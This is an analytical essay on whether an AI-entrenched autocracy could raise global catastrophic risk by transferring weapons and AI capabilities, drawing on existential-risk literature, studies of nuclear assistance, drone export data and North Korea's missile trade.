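# Transfer of Dangerous Military and AI Capabilities from Autocracies to Allies and Proxies

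## The argument and its terms

An autocracy is a state in which free elections cannot remove the rulers and independent institutions cannot check them. Autocracies that looked secure have often fallen to a lost war, a revolt or a bungled succession. But a regime that used artificial intelligence (AI) well enough in surveillance, policing, administration and war could make its fall from within very unlikely. Such a state is an entrenched AI autocracy. If one country became an entrenched AI autocracy and every other country stayed free of its rule, could it still raise the risk of catastrophe for everyone through the weapons and technology it gives away, sells or loses?

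An autocracy confined to one country can still affect people abroad, because military technology spreads. Governments arm their friends, officials sell secrets, and buyers resell what they bought. Without such transfers, the people inside the country would lose a great deal, perhaps permanently, but foreigners would carry on much as before. It is harder to say whether the transfers endanger humanity as a whole, and the answer depends first on what counts as such a danger.

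### Catastrophes and risk factors

In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) defines existential risks as those that threaten to destroy humanity's long-term potential. Extinction would most plainly destroy it, but Ord also includes a collapse of civilisation from which nobody recovers and dystopias in which people are locked into a failed world forever. He does not count a new dark age, however terrible, if it eventually ends. An existential catastrophe is therefore human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential.

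A permanent tyranny over one country does not clear that bar, since most of humanity keeps its future, but it may still matter. Philosophers disagree about how to define existential catastrophe. Hilary Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, discusses whether to define it as a loss of potential or a loss of expected value, and the two definitions might treat partial losses differently. In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, an interview with the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Ord said that an event that halved humanity's potential would be half as bad as an existential catastrophe. By that reckoning, a regime that permanently held a fifth of humanity would do roughly a fifth of the damage, if potential is proportional to population, which it may not be.

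The worry about transfers is a different one. It concerns the other four-fifths.

Ord defines an existential risk factor as something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely without being one itself. The EA Forum's *Existential risk factor* calls the opposite, something that makes such a catastrophe less likely, a security factor. Ord measures a risk factor by how much total existential risk would fall if the factor were removed for the coming century and everything else stayed the same. His example is war between great powers. He puts total existential risk over the century at about one in six, and thinks that a guarantee against great-power war would remove roughly a tenth of that, or between one and two percentage points. Such a war could matter this much without killing everyone, because the threat of it undermines the cooperation needed to address other dangers and drives states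 to build weapons.

A regional autocracy could also be treated as a risk factor. It would leave most of humanity's potential intact, but it may change the odds that this potential survives. It might do so by fighting its rivals, racing them, or arming others, and these routes overlap. Because of such overlap, the contributions of different risk factors do not have to add up to one, as Ord explains in the same 80,000 Hours interview. Preventing great-power war, for example, would also remove part of the danger from spreading weapons, and that part should not be counted twice.

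Ord warns, though, that the idea of a risk factor is dangerous, because so many good causes, including better education, can pass for ways of lowering existential risk. The size of the effect therefore matters, and estimates of it are uncertain. *A critique of The Precipice*, which four people wrote for a "red team" exercise, praises the concept but doubts the estimates. It notes that nobody gets feedback on forecasts of unprecedented events, and it finds no evidence that forecasting is useful more than about five years ahead. This criticism seems fair, and it applies to Ord's estimate of a tenth as much as to any figure for arms transfers.

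### One country lost

In *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, first published by 80,000 Hours in 2024, Stephen Clare considers whether tyranny could become permanent. He focuses on totalitarian states, a subset of autocracies that enforce the complete subservience of their whole population. A stable one would do so for many centuries. Clare writes that such a regime could ruin humanity's entire future only if it emerged, came to dominate all or much of the world, and then entrenched itself indefinitely. Foreign enemies, internal resistance and the death of the leader have brought down past regimes, and he thinks AI might help a dictator deal with each.

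In one of Clare's scenarios, "One country is lost", a totalitarian government in a single large country uses surveillance, AI and other technology to control its population indefinitely, while the rest of the world escapes. The government could buy, copy or steal these tools rather than invent them, so its entrenchment might begin with a transfer. Clare thinks totalitarianism may be most likely to shape the long-term future by capturing one great power. Autocracy is already common (V-Dem, a research institute, classifies about half of all countries as autocracies), and a great power influences matters well beyond its borders, such as the governance of space.

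Clare's estimate is for something larger, the chance that a leader or group uses technology to entrench itself in power. He gives a 25 per cent chance that technology makes this possible over roughly the next century, a 25 per cent chance that someone then tries it, and a 5 per cent chance that they gain a decisive advantage over their rivals and succeed. The product is 0.3 per cent, or about 1 in 330. The first version of the article used smaller guesses and arrived at 1 in 30,000, which 80,000 Hours updated in response to feedback. Since the estimate changed roughly a hundredfold between versions, it is little more than a way of laying out his assumptions, and Clare is frank about how uncertain he is.

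The 5 per cent estimate appears to exclude a regime that keeps control of its own country but never overcomes its rivals abroad, although Clare lists that scenario. It should be more likely than the global version because it requires less, but Clare gives no separate estimate for it. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom 80,000 Hours cites, estimates a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government will arise within the next thousand years and last at least a thousand years. His estimate drops to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries does not shrink in that time. So if the world stays divided, permanent tyranny within one country is the greater concern.

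David Althaus, who has written on the risks from malevolent leaders, objected to the original estimate of 1 in 30,000. He agreed that no totalitarian regime is likely to control most of humanity's future, but he thought control of a sizeable part was much more likely. He put the chance that a totalitarian or fanatical regime would control such a part, and cause suffering on an astronomical scale indefinitely, at perhaps more than 1 per cent. He disputed Clare's assumption that other countries would have strong reasons to resist, arguing that autocracies often help one another. Germany, Italy and Japan did so in the 1940s, and Russia, China, Iran, North Korea and Venezuela seem to have formed a loose alliance today. He guessed that autocracies account for 20 to 25 per cent of the world economy, and what he called a naive extrapolation would give them a similar share of the future.

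The extrapolation is weak because it assumes that today's shares stay fixed and that none of these governments ever reforms. The point about cooperation is better. Cambridge Blog's *The Authoritarian International* (2023) describes officials of authoritarian states meeting constantly at every level to look for best practices, because the fall of one regime can bring down its neighbours, as in the Arab Spring. This is evidence that they share methods of staying in power, but it doesn't show that they share weapons. Today's group also has no common ideology (Iran's rulers are clerics, China's are communists), and its members may stop cooperating once the opportunity passes. Althaus grants that the alliance is loose but fears that a common hatred of Western democracy could hold it together.

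Clare and Althaus both focus mainly on what such a regime would do to the people under it. Its effect on other dangers differs sharply depending on whether it is global or regional. Rose Hadshar (2025), in *Extreme power concentration*, points out that if one country held all power, the risk of great-power war would disappear, and that catastrophic misuse of bioweapons would be much less likely if only one actor had dangerous capabilities. She thinks it is unclear whether concentrated power would raise or lower other risks on balance. A regional autocracy brings neither benefit. It still has rivals and, unlike a world government, has allies and customers it could arm.

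### Five links

The argument is that an autocracy endangers everyone through the military and AI capabilities it passes to allies and proxies. The supplier is the state that a capability comes from, and the recipient is the state or group that gets it.

1. The regime has a capability that could do great harm.
2. It supplies the capability to someone else, or fails to keep it in.
3. The recipient can use it.
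4. The capability then escapes the supplier's control.
5. The danger this adds is global.

All five have to hold, and each can fail on its own. A government may closely monitor its citizens but have nothing that threatens a foreign city, let alone humanity. Or it may have such a weapon and not share it, and the apparatus that makes a regime hard to overthrow might also make it hard to steal from. Recipients may lack the crews, spare parts, money or computing power to do much with what they receive. If they can use it, the change can be large. Long-range missiles, for example, give a weak state some power projection, the ability to use military force in another country's territory.

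A supplier can lose control of a capability when the recipient uses it in ways the supplier never wanted, or when the recipient passes it to a third party, with or without the supplier's consent. The second case is called an onward transfer. Proxies are harder to classify because they are armed non-state groups that a state supports and partly directs, and the degree of direction varies widely. If the supplier keeps firm control, its enemies know whom to threaten, and the danger comes more from that state's foreign policy than from the spread of the technology.

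The last step of the argument, from transfer to global danger, is the hardest to establish. Transferred weapons usually kill people in a particular war and place. A transfer bears on existential risk only if it involves something that could kill on a vast scale, such as an engineered pathogen, or pulls great powers into a war they would otherwise have avoided. Past sales and leaks are good evidence on whether states supply dangerous capabilities, whether recipients can handle them, and who ends up in control of them. But none has ended in an existential catastrophe, so the last step rests only on inference.

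### Compared with what?

Even if every link held, entrenchment would not necessarily be to blame. Ord's button has to replace the regime with something, because the laboratories and the arsenal would still be there. The proper comparison is with what the same state would have transferred under another government. If it would have sold the same missiles to the same buyers whoever ruled, entrenchment adds nothing to the danger. If the alternative was a brittle dictatorship that collapsed and left its stores unguarded, entrenchment might even make the world a little safer. Democracies also supply weapons and lose secrets, and a buyer with three other sellers is not much worse off when one stops selling.

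Comparing an entrenched autocracy with an ordinary one that could still fall isolates the effect of permanence, while comparing it with a democracy also brings in every other difference between the two kinds of government. An entrenched autocracy could prove a worse supplier than a democracy but no worse than an ordinary dictatorship. The objection would then be to autocracy, and would have little to do with the permanence that AI brings.

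### What changes hands

A transfer is any act that passes a capability to another state or group. Forms of transfer differ most in what the recipient keeps if the supplier cuts it off.

| Form | Example | After the supplier cuts the recipient off |
|---|---|---|
| Finished weapons | Missiles; one-way attack drones, which are cheap long-range drones that destroy themselves on their targets | The recipient can use its stock until it runs out |
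| Parts | Engines, electronics | Assembly stops unless another source turns up |
| Factories | A production line and its machine tools | Output continues if the recipient can feed and repair the line |
| Knowledge | Designs, training, visiting engineers | The recipient keeps whatever its people have learned |
| Software | Model weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained AI model | Copies go on working wherever there is enough computing power |
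| Services | Satellite images; use of an AI model that runs on the supplier's computers | The capability ends almost at once |

A single deal can combine several of these. A buyer may start by assembling imported kits and gradually move to local manufacture, a process called localisation. Designs alone may not be enough, because much of the skill needed to use them is tacit knowledge, which nobody can write down in full and people learn mainly by working with those who have it. By contrast, anyone with an AI model's weights and enough computing power can run the model. When a developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, as with an open-weight model, the transfer has no particular recipient. The political scientist Matthew Kroenig uses the term "sensitive nuclear assistance" for help with weapon design, weapons-grade material, or the plants that make it, so the term spans several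 categories in the table.

Three historical cases test the argument. North Korea exported ballistic missiles and the means to make them, largely for money. The Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan ran a network that sold nuclear technology from his country's weapons programme to foreign buyers. Iran supplied Russia with Shahed-136 one-way attack drones for the war in Ukraine, then helped it manufacture its own version, the Geran-2.

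## Why governments supply dangerous technology

A government that helps another state get nuclear weapons risks being threatened by them later. Yet *Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig 2009) counts six governments that gave such help between 1945 and 2000. There are two common explanations. One is that suppliers need money, so a poor or isolated regime will sell whatever it has to anyone who can pay. The other is that suppliers want to constrain a rival, and arming the rival's enemies is an inexpensive way to do it.

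If governments supply dangerous technology for money, poor regimes are the main concern, and almost anyone could be a customer. If they supply it for strategic reasons, a rich regime may do so as readily as a poor one, perhaps for free, but it will choose its recipients carefully and refuse anyone whose weapons could constrain it. Kroenig (2010), in *Exporting the Bomb*, calls the financial explanation the conventional wisdom on nuclear transfers and says that it is essentially incorrect.

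### Who loses when the bomb spreads

Kroenig starts from the observation that new nuclear arsenals hurt powerful states more than weak ones. He defines one state as powerful relative to another if it could invade the other with ground troops. The United States could do this almost everywhere, while a regional power may be able to invade only its neighbours.

When a weaker country acquires the bomb, a state that could once have invaded it can no longer do so without risking nuclear retaliation. The stronger state's threats to invade lose credibility, so it has less bargaining power even in peacetime. Because its forces can reach the region, a crisis there may draw it in. It also has to divert diplomats and spies to deal with the new arsenal, and its promises of protection matter less to allies that have bombs of their own. According to George Michael's review of *Exporting the Bomb*, the book-length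 version of the theory adds that one new nuclear state may prompt others to follow.

A state that could never have invaded the newly armed country is harmed very little, because it had no credible threat of invasion to lose. It may even gain if the new arsenal constrains a stronger rival.

Kroenig draws three predictions from this reasoning. The weaker a state is relative to a possible recipient, the more likely it is to provide nuclear help. A state is also more likely to help if the two share an enemy, because the recipient's bomb will limit what that enemy can do. It is less likely to help if it depends on a superpower for its defence. Superpowers can send forces anywhere, so they lose from the spread of nuclear weapons anywhere, and they press other states not to supply the technology. A state that needs their protection has good reason to comply.

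A government's power varies with the recipient, so it might refuse to help a neighbour it could invade but help a distant country it could not reach. Kroenig uses this to explain why Russia and China minded Iran's nuclear programme less than the United States did. He argues that they had less to lose and might have welcomed a constraint on the United States, whereas American officials tended to assume that they misunderstood the threat or had business interests in Iran.

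Kroenig (2009), in an article also called *Exporting the Bomb*, tested the predictions on a new dataset of sensitive nuclear assistance from 1951 to 2000. He found that the potential supplier's strategic position mattered most, and he found no support for explanations based on economic motives. Good Authority's summary of the results, *Why Do States Share Nuclear Secrets?* (2008), reports that all three predictions held and that states that had signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) were also less likely to supply assistance.

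The low prices are also evidence that suppliers were not desperate for cash. Kroenig notes that recipients often got large amounts of sensitive material and technology at little or no cost, because the supplier wanted them to have it.

### France and Israel

In 1958 Israel's nuclear programme consisted only of an atomic energy commission and a small research reactor. At Dimona, in the Negev desert, France then built a large reactor and a reprocessing plant to separate plutonium from used fuel. It also gave Israel a weapon design, trained Israeli scientists and let Israeli observers attend French nuclear tests. According to Kroenig, Israel could assemble its first weapon by 1967.

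France was then fighting an independence movement in Algeria that Egypt, under Gamal Abdel Nasser, supported. Egypt was also Israel's leading Arab opponent, so an Israeli bomb would constrain a common enemy. The Wilson Center's *Book Discussion* with Kroenig recounts that the United States, by contrast, turned down Israel's requests for help and tried to stop the French. In a 1963 estimate, American intelligence analysts warned that a clash in the region could accidentally escalate into one between the superpowers. France did not share these concerns. By the time American intelligence agencies grasped how far the Israeli programme had gone, they had few ways left to stop it.

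In a review of *Exporting the Bomb*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2012) says he distrusts quantitative models of political choices but thinks Kroenig's theory works exceptionally well here. The French archives are open, so historians can see who made the decisions and why, and the record appears to support the theory.

Michael describes France as a nuclear-armed state that was not vulnerable to superpower pressure, but France did not test a bomb until 1960, after the help had begun. France also had military reach in the region. Its troops landed in Egypt, next door to Israel, during the Suez crisis of 1956, and left under American and Soviet pressure. France's weakness relative to Israel and its independence from the superpowers were therefore both matters of degree, and the common enemy seems to be the main reason for the help.

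### The Soviet Union and China

From 1958 to 1960, the Soviet Union "loaned" China key parts for a uranium-enrichment plant at Lanzhou and a plutonium-reprocessing plant at Jiuquan, and trained Chinese technicians. On power alone, it should have refused to help, because it had a long border with China and could have invaded it. Kroenig attributes the aid partly to the 1958 Taiwan Strait crisis, after which Moscow feared that the United States, their common enemy, would attack the Chinese mainland, and wanted to strengthen China's ability to deter such an attack.

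The Soviet government under Nikita Khrushchev soon decided that a China with nuclear weapons would harm its interests in Asia, and stopped helping China develop them. But the help China had already received contributed to its first nuclear test, in 1964. Michael writes that by the late 1960s the Soviet Union was considering an attack on the arsenal it had helped to start.

This reversal fits the theory less well than it first appears to. The Soviet army could reach China as easily in 1958 as in 1960, but by 1960 the alliance was falling apart. If the shared enemy explains the help and the shared border explains the withdrawal, the theory could have explained either outcome. A simpler explanation would be that states help their allies and stop when the alliance breaks down.

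Kroenig later tested that simpler account against his own, using the great powers' policies towards new nuclear states from 1945 to 2000. He found some support for both, but significantly more for his own, which is based on power projection. The test is only partly about supply, because it covers opposition to other countries' arsenals as well as help with them.

Later transfers fit the common-enemy prediction more easily. China later helped Pakistan, with which it shared an enemy in India. Argentina, which belonged to an American-led defence treaty, fits the prediction about superpower pressure. In 1985 it considered supplying Libya with reprocessing facilities but dropped the plan when the United States objected.

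### Few cases and a narrow definition

All of this rests on very little data. *Importing the Bomb* lists 14 supplier-recipient pairs, involving six suppliers and 12 recipients. Kroenig required at least two sources for each case. He grants that the list could be missing secret transfers, but argues that these generally come to light within a few years.

*Importing the Bomb* also shows how much a few countries can change the statistics. It examines how sensitive help affects the recipient, not why suppliers give it. Kroenig studied 156 countries using a Cox proportional-hazards model, which estimates how far each factor multiplies a country's chance of acquiring the bomb in a given year. Sensitive help had a coefficient of 2.09 on a logarithmic scale, which means that it multiplied this chance by about eight, an increase of 711 per cent. Among the 18 countries already running weapons programmes,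 the increase was 338 per cent.

These are large effects, but only three of the nine countries that had acquired the bomb by 2000 had received sensitive help first: China, Israel and Pakistan. The result holds if any one of them is left out, but it was no longer statistically significant when Kroenig removed any two. Bowen, Tariq and Weisfeiler, in *Replication data for: Nuclear Assistance Does Not Cause Nuclear Proliferation*, say that broader measures of a state's capacity overturn the finding. Perhaps countries that could have built a bomb anyway also attracted help. The study of suppliers' motives draws on the same few transfers, so its results are probably fragile too.

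The definition of sensitive assistance also matters. Kroenig draws the line at plants that can make weapons material, though he admits that it is often fuzzy in practice. Wellerstein points to a case that this definition wrongly excludes. The United States let British scientists work on the Manhattan Project, its wartime bomb programme, and essentially accepted that this would lead to a British bomb. Counting that as sensitive assistance would add a case of a superpower helping an ally, which the theory says superpowers avoid.

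The definition also affects Kroenig's finding that economic motives do not matter. Michael complains that Kroenig gives too little weight to economic incentives, and names North Korea's help to Syria and Russia's to Iran as deals in which money appears to have mattered a great deal. But North Korea is suspected of helping with a reactor, and Russia built Iran a nuclear power station. Kroenig excludes reactors, along with bombers and ballistic missiles, so his data leave out much of the trade in which money is the most likely motive. The finding may well be right for the most dangerous kinds of nuclear help, but it is weak evidence about missiles or drones, which do the supplier less strategic harm and can be sold in large numbers.

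The model also treats each state as a single actor with one set of interests. Wellerstein thinks this fits Pakistan badly, because its government was fractured and a sum too small to matter to the state could be very tempting to an individual. A regression on national income would not detect such bribes. Wellerstein also finds it hard to see what Kroenig means in practice by calling the theory "probabilistic", since that makes it difficult to say which cases would count against it.

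### Civilian help

Most nuclear trade is civilian. In *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, Fuhrmann (2009) analysed more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements that pairs of states signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that suppliers use these agreements to strengthen allies, to build ties with their enemies' enemies and, if they are democracies, to support other democracies. He found very little support for the idea that norms against the spread of nuclear weapons guide suppliers' choices. These motives are close to those Kroenig describes, and the evidence for them comes from a far larger sample than his 14 pairs of countries.

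Fuhrmann and Kroenig disagree about whether civilian nuclear help spreads nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann, in *Spreading Temptation*, concludes that even help that looks innocuous, such as training scientists or providing research reactors, makes the recipient more likely to seek nuclear weapons and eventually get them. Kroenig tested whether foreign help with a reactor had that effect and found, if anything, the opposite. He suggests that the NPT's bargain may be working, with countries giving up the option of a bomb in return for civilian technology.

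Others are more optimistic. *Supply to Deny* argues that studies like these overshadow the role of nuclear supply in efforts to stop proliferation. Power Systems Design reports the argument that a civilian programme draws the attention of foreign intelligence agencies and makes a country dependent on a few suppliers it cannot risk losing. The dispute is unresolved, but if Fuhrmann is right, a supplier can spread dangerous capabilities without wanting to, and he counts the United States among such suppliers.

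Fuhrmann's work also suggests that governments sell for money but refuse some buyers for strategic reasons. *Exporting Mass Destruction?* (2008), which examines American exports of dual-use goods (those with both civilian and weapons uses) to 128 countries, proposes that governments try to maximise their gains from this trade but restrict it where they see a threat.

### Autocratic and democratic suppliers

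The nuclear record does not single out autocracies as suppliers. Sorted by supplier, Kroenig's list looks like this:

| Supplier | Government | Recipients, with the year help began |
|---|---|---|
| France | Democracy | Israel (1959), Japan (1971), Pakistan (1974), Taiwan (1975), Egypt (1980) |
| Italy | Democracy | Iraq (1976) |
| West Germany | Democracy | Brazil (1979) |
| Soviet Union | Autocracy | China (1958) |
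| China | Autocracy | Pakistan (1981), Iran (1984 or later), Algeria (1986) |
| Pakistan | Mixed | Iran (1987 or later), Libya (1997), North Korea (1997) |

Democracies account for seven of the 14 pairs, and France alone for five. Clear autocracies account for four. The other three involve Pakistan, which is hard to classify because it had elected governments for most of the 1990s while the army kept control of the nuclear programme. Democracies sometimes gave the more serious kinds of help too, as when France gave Israel a weapon design.

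However, democracies were the suppliers in seven of the eight pairs up to 1980 and in none of the six after that. Someone who looked only at the last two decades of the century would therefore conclude that supplying dangerous technology is something autocracies do, with Pakistan as a partial exception.

But France changed its policy around 1980 without becoming more democratic, at a time when the main supplier states had begun to coordinate their restraint. China, which remained an autocracy, later changed its policy too. It once advocated the spread of nuclear weapons to poor countries and has since become a strong supporter of non-proliferation, a change that Michael, following Kroenig, connects with its rise as a regional power. If both democracies and autocracies can start and stop supplying dangerous technology, something other than regime type probably explains most of their behavior.

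Regime type could still have an effect of its own. Good Authority lists four influences from Kroenig's study: relative power, common enemies, superpower pressure and treaty membership. Regime type is not on the list, but that does not show it has no effect. With only six suppliers, it would be hard for any statistical method to separate the effect of being an autocracy from that of being weak, distant or without a patron. The raw counts also leave out states that could have supplied and did not, so they are not rates. None of Kroenig's three predictions refers to how a government stays in power, so if permanence matters, it must work through the factors they name or in a way he did not consider.

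Armed drones offer more transfers to compare, and their spread does correlate with regime type. *Who's prone to drone?* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2022) examines which countries pursued and obtained armed drones between 1994 and 2019. Until 2010, whether a country was a democracy made no significant difference. From 2011, non-democracies were significantly more likely to get them. The paper attributes the change to China's entry into the export market, which made drones easier to obtain, especially for non-democracies.

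*China Has Made Drone Warfare Global*, published in Majalla by the same three researchers, reports that only the United States, Britain and Israel had armed drones before 2011. Another 18 countries obtained them by 2019. Eleven of those bought from China, and nine of the 11 were non-democracies when they first bought. Over the same period the United States exported armed drones only to France. Overall, non-democracies were more than eight times as likely as democracies to acquire them.

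However, this finding is about buyers. It shows that an autocratic supplier opened the market to other autocracies, but democracy only partly explains American restraint. The United States belongs to the Missile Technology Control Regime, a voluntary 1987 agreement that discourages exports of systems able to carry more than 500 kilograms further than 300 kilometres. The agreement was meant for missiles but also covered large drones. China is not a formal member, and claims that its export models fall just below the limits. In July 2020 the Trump administration reinterpreted the rules to remove slower drones from the strictest category, and it soon approved sales to Taiwan and to the United Arab Emirates, which is not a democracy.

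Democracies also export military drones. *CNAS Releases Open Source Dataset on Drone Proliferation* (Campbell, 2024) describes how Israel and the United States used their dominance of the market to regulate the spread of military drones until Iran, China and Turkey entered it. Yet *How Global Demand for Military Drones is Transforming International Security and Geopolitics* (Feldstein, 2023) lists Israel with Iran and Turkey as the regional powers driving drone exports, helped by low costs and minimal export restrictions. JNS's *Israel the world leader in kamikaze drone sales, study finds* reports that Israel leads in sales of one-way drones.

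For armed drones more broadly, JNS gives totals for 1995 to 2023 from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank. Turkey made 47 transfers, China 34, the United States 12 and Iran eight. Turkey holds contested elections but has jailed leading opposition politicians, so it is unclear whether to count it as an autocracy. Autocracies made nearly nine-tenths of these transfers if Turkey is included among them, and about two-fifths if it is not. Turkey's share has also grown. Since 2018 it has made 65 per cent of the armed-drone sales by the three largest suppliers, against 26 per cent for China and 8 per cent for the United States, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Türkiye leads as top drone supplier*. Because the autocracies' share depends so heavily on how Turkey is classified, these figures support only weak conclusions about regime type.

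Money and strategy are also harder to separate for drones than for nuclear weapons. According to an article in Foreign Affairs (2022), arms sales raise revenue for the state and help to pay for research, while also winning concessions, countering rivals and strengthening military ties. *The Geopolitics of Drone Exports* (Tank, Funaiole and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes drone exports as both a tool of foreign policy and a source of income. A supplier of drones rarely has to choose between money and strategy, because a few armed drones in a distant country do not stop anyone from invading it.

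China and the United States differ most clearly in the conditions they attach to drone sales. From 2015, American policy required buyers to follow international law and not to use the drones for unlawful force or surveillance against their own people, and Washington could cut off spare parts and ammunition to buyers who broke these rules. China imposes fewer restrictions, and a retired Chinese general has called this one of its main advantages in selling arms. Governments that would not have met the American conditions, or resented them, could therefore buy from China instead.

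## North Korean missiles, sold for money

The financial explanation looks strongest for ballistic missiles, which Kroenig left out of his data on suppliers. In June 1998, North Korea's state news agency said that the country exported missiles to obtain foreign money because American economic pressure had left it few other sources, and called this "the option we could not but take".

North Korea's missile business grew out of some Scud-Bs, Soviet missiles with a range of about 300 kilometres, that Egypt passed on to it in 1976. North Korean engineers copied them and successfully tested their own version in 1984, according to the Wisconsin Project's chronology, *North Korea Missile Milestones*.

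Iran became North Korea's first large customer. It was at war with Iraq and struggling to keep its American-made aircraft flying, and missiles gave it another way to hit distant cities. It had obtained some Soviet Scuds second-hand from Libya and Syria, and in 1985 it began firing them at Iraqi cities. That year it also agreed to finance North Korea's Scud programme in exchange for the technology and an option to buy the missiles. The two governments signed a $500 million arms deal in 1987, and North Korea delivered about 100 Scud-Bs in 1987 and 1988. In the last eight months of the war, Iran and Iraq each carried out hundreds of missile strikes.

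### Counting the deliveries

Sellers and buyers of ballistic missiles rarely publish what they trade. In *Ballistic Trajectory* (2011), the analyst Joshua Pollack reconstructed the trade from the Congressional Research Service's annual reports on arms deliveries, which draw on unclassified American government data. The reports round most figures to the nearest ten, group them into four-year periods, and list North Korea only under "All Others". Because the periods overlap, Pollack could usually work out the year of a delivery by comparing successive reports. He began his count in 1987 because North Korea seems to have been the only country in its category exporting such missiles from that year onwards.

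He found that developing countries received roughly 1,200 ballistic missiles between 1987 and 2009, and that more than 40 per cent came from North Korea. More than 80 per cent of the North Korean missiles arrived before 1994. That implies about 400 missiles in the first seven years and perhaps 80 to 100 in the next 16.

The count is approximate and leaves out any delivery that American intelligence missed. But South Korea's defence ministry gave a similar figure in 2003, saying that the North had exported about 400 Scuds and missile-related components since the mid-1980s. The ministry counted Iraq among the buyers, but Pollack reports that Iraqi officials negotiated with North Korea from 1999 to 2002 and got nothing.

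Seven countries bought complete missiles: Iran, Syria, Egypt, Libya, Yemen, the United Arab Emirates and Pakistan. The buyers included both enemies and partners of the United States. Pollack describes North Korea in this period as willing to sell to almost anyone, without conditions.

From the mid-1990s the trade shifted to parts, materials and factories. No comparable dataset covers these, so Pollack used reports of seized shipments. Seizures of North Korean missile cargo peaked between 1996 and 2000, when deliveries of complete missiles were at their lowest. In the largest known case, Indian officials stopped the North Korean ship *Kuwolsan* in June 1999. Its papers listed water-refining equipment, but it carried machine tools, missile components, testing instruments and engineers' drawings, which one Indian official called "an entire assembly line" for Scuds. American intelligence officials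 said the shipment was on its way to Libya.

Seizures are an imperfect measure of the arms trade because governments search harder in some years than in others. After 2000, they searched harder but found fewer missile parts and more North Korean rockets, tanks and air-defence equipment. Pollack takes this as a sign that the missile trade really had declined, and the inference seems sound.

### Why the market shrank

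Other suppliers lost business too. Nearly 90 per cent of the deliveries in Pollack's data took place before 1994, and North Korea's share of the much smaller market that remained rose to almost two-thirds. China and Russia had by then accepted limits on missile exports, which could explain why they sold less. North Korea had accepted no such limits and still had missiles to sell, but it lacked buyers.

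Almost all the demand had come from the Middle East, where governments were arming against one another during and after the Iran-Iraq War. Yemen and the United Arab Emirates each wanted only a small arsenal, for prestige or deterrence, and then needed few new missiles except as replacements. The Gulf War of 1991 also made ballistic missiles less attractive, because Iraq fired them at four countries and still lost, while the American-led coalition won with aircraft and cruise missiles. Governments on good terms with the West could buy aircraft and missile defences instead.

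Other buyers had learned to make their own missiles. 38 North's *North Korea's Shrinking Role in the Global Missile Market*, a shorter version of Pollack's study, says that five of the seven customers (all but Yemen and the Emirates) had mostly moved from buying missiles to buying factories and the parts to use in them. These sales gave customers the means to replace North Korea, because a buyer that can run a factory eventually needs its supplier less.

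The evidence that interdiction caused the decline is weaker. In 2003 the United States launched the Proliferation Security Initiative, under which governments cooperate to stop suspicious cargoes. Two years later a Danish ambassador claimed that the initiative had significantly reduced missile shipments, and the State Department endorsed the claim. Pollack finds that deliveries of complete missiles had collapsed a decade before the initiative and did not change after 2003.

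Pressure on buyers seems to have worked better. In late 2002 Spanish warships stopped the *So San*, a North Korean freighter carrying 15 Scuds to Yemen under a Cambodian flag. The United States decided it had no authority to hold the ship and let it go. Yemen got its missiles but promised Washington that it would buy no more. A year later Libya agreed to give up its missile programme, which had received North Korean help. The trade in parts slowed at about this time. Western pressure is a more plausible explanation for this slowdown than for the earlier fall in sales of complete missiles, although 38 North says the reasons are not completely clear.

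### How much money it made

Estimates of North Korea's earnings from missiles differ widely, and none of them rests on accounts that anyone outside the country can check.

| Figure | Where it comes from | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million (1987) | An arms deal with Iran | One deal, which covered more than missiles |
| About $1 billion a year (1997) | Ko Young-hwan, a defector from the foreign ministry, testifying to the US Senate | One man's testimony |
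| $1 billion a year (2000) | North Korea's own price for ending its exports of missile technology | A bargaining position, not a record of sales |
| $580 million (2001) | A 2003 report in the Japanese newspaper *Yomiuri Shimbun*, covering the Middle East only | An estimate of what North Korea "is believed" to have sold |

A rough calculation from the Iranian deal makes earnings in the hundreds of millions of dollars a year plausible for the boom years. If all $500 million had paid for 90 to 100 Scuds, each would have cost between $5 million and $5.6 million. The real price was presumably lower because the deal included other arms. At these upper-bound prices, the 400 or so missiles delivered between 1987 and 1993 would have brought in about $300 million a year.

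These estimates are harder to believe for later years. At the same price, $580 million would pay for more than 100 Scuds, at least as many complete missiles as North Korea seems to have delivered from 1994 to 2009. Longer-range missiles cost more, and parts, factories and secret deliveries would add to the total, so this does not prove the estimate wrong. But most of the money would have to come from sales missing from Pollack's count. By 2011, 38 North was calling press reports of hundreds of millions of dollars a year out of date at best.

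North Korea plainly wanted the money, but it may not have made very much for much of the period, which affects how far the financial motive can explain the sales.

### What buyers made of the Nodong

The transfer of the Nodong mattered more in the long run than that of the Scud, an old missile with a short range. North Korea first tested the Nodong successfully in 1993. It can fly up to about 1,300 kilometres, far enough to reach Israel from western Iran.

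Iran acquired Nodong technology in the early 1990s and used it to develop its own missile, the Shahab-3. It still needed help in November 1999, when North Korea sold it 12 engines of the type that powers the Shahab-3's first stage, according to American intelligence officials cited by the Wisconsin Project. A North Korean defector who described himself as a missile guidance expert told a Senate subcommittee that he had helped test-fire a missile in Iran as early as 1989, which suggests that Iran was buying tacit knowledge as well as equipment.

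By 2010 Iran had about 1,000 ballistic missiles, the largest arsenal in the Middle East. It had been localising production for some two decades, and American intelligence agencies thought it was moving towards self-sufficiency, though almost certainly still importing some key components.

Benazir Bhutto, Pakistan's former prime minister, admitted in 2004 that her country had also obtained missile technology from North Korea after she visited Pyongyang in December 1993. Khan Research Laboratories, A. Q. Khan's institution, developed the Ghauri missile from the Nodong, and Pakistan is suspected of having paid partly in centrifuge technology for enriching uranium. Pollack finds no sign that Pakistan imported complete missiles after 1996.

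Both countries then tried to sell missiles themselves. Khan's laboratories were marketing missiles based on North Korean technology by 1999, apparently without finding a buyer, and Iran has offered at least one type for export. Syria, which got Scuds and later production help from North Korea, has been accused of passing Scud-Ds to Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group. North Korea had no obvious way to prevent any of this, and there is little sign that it wanted to.

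The results depended heavily on the buyer. Iran and Pakistan had enough engineers and managers to absorb the technology, and both built new types of missile. Egypt and Syria made slower progress. The United Arab Emirates and Yemen seem never to have tried to absorb the technology, so they got only a limited stock of ageing weapons.

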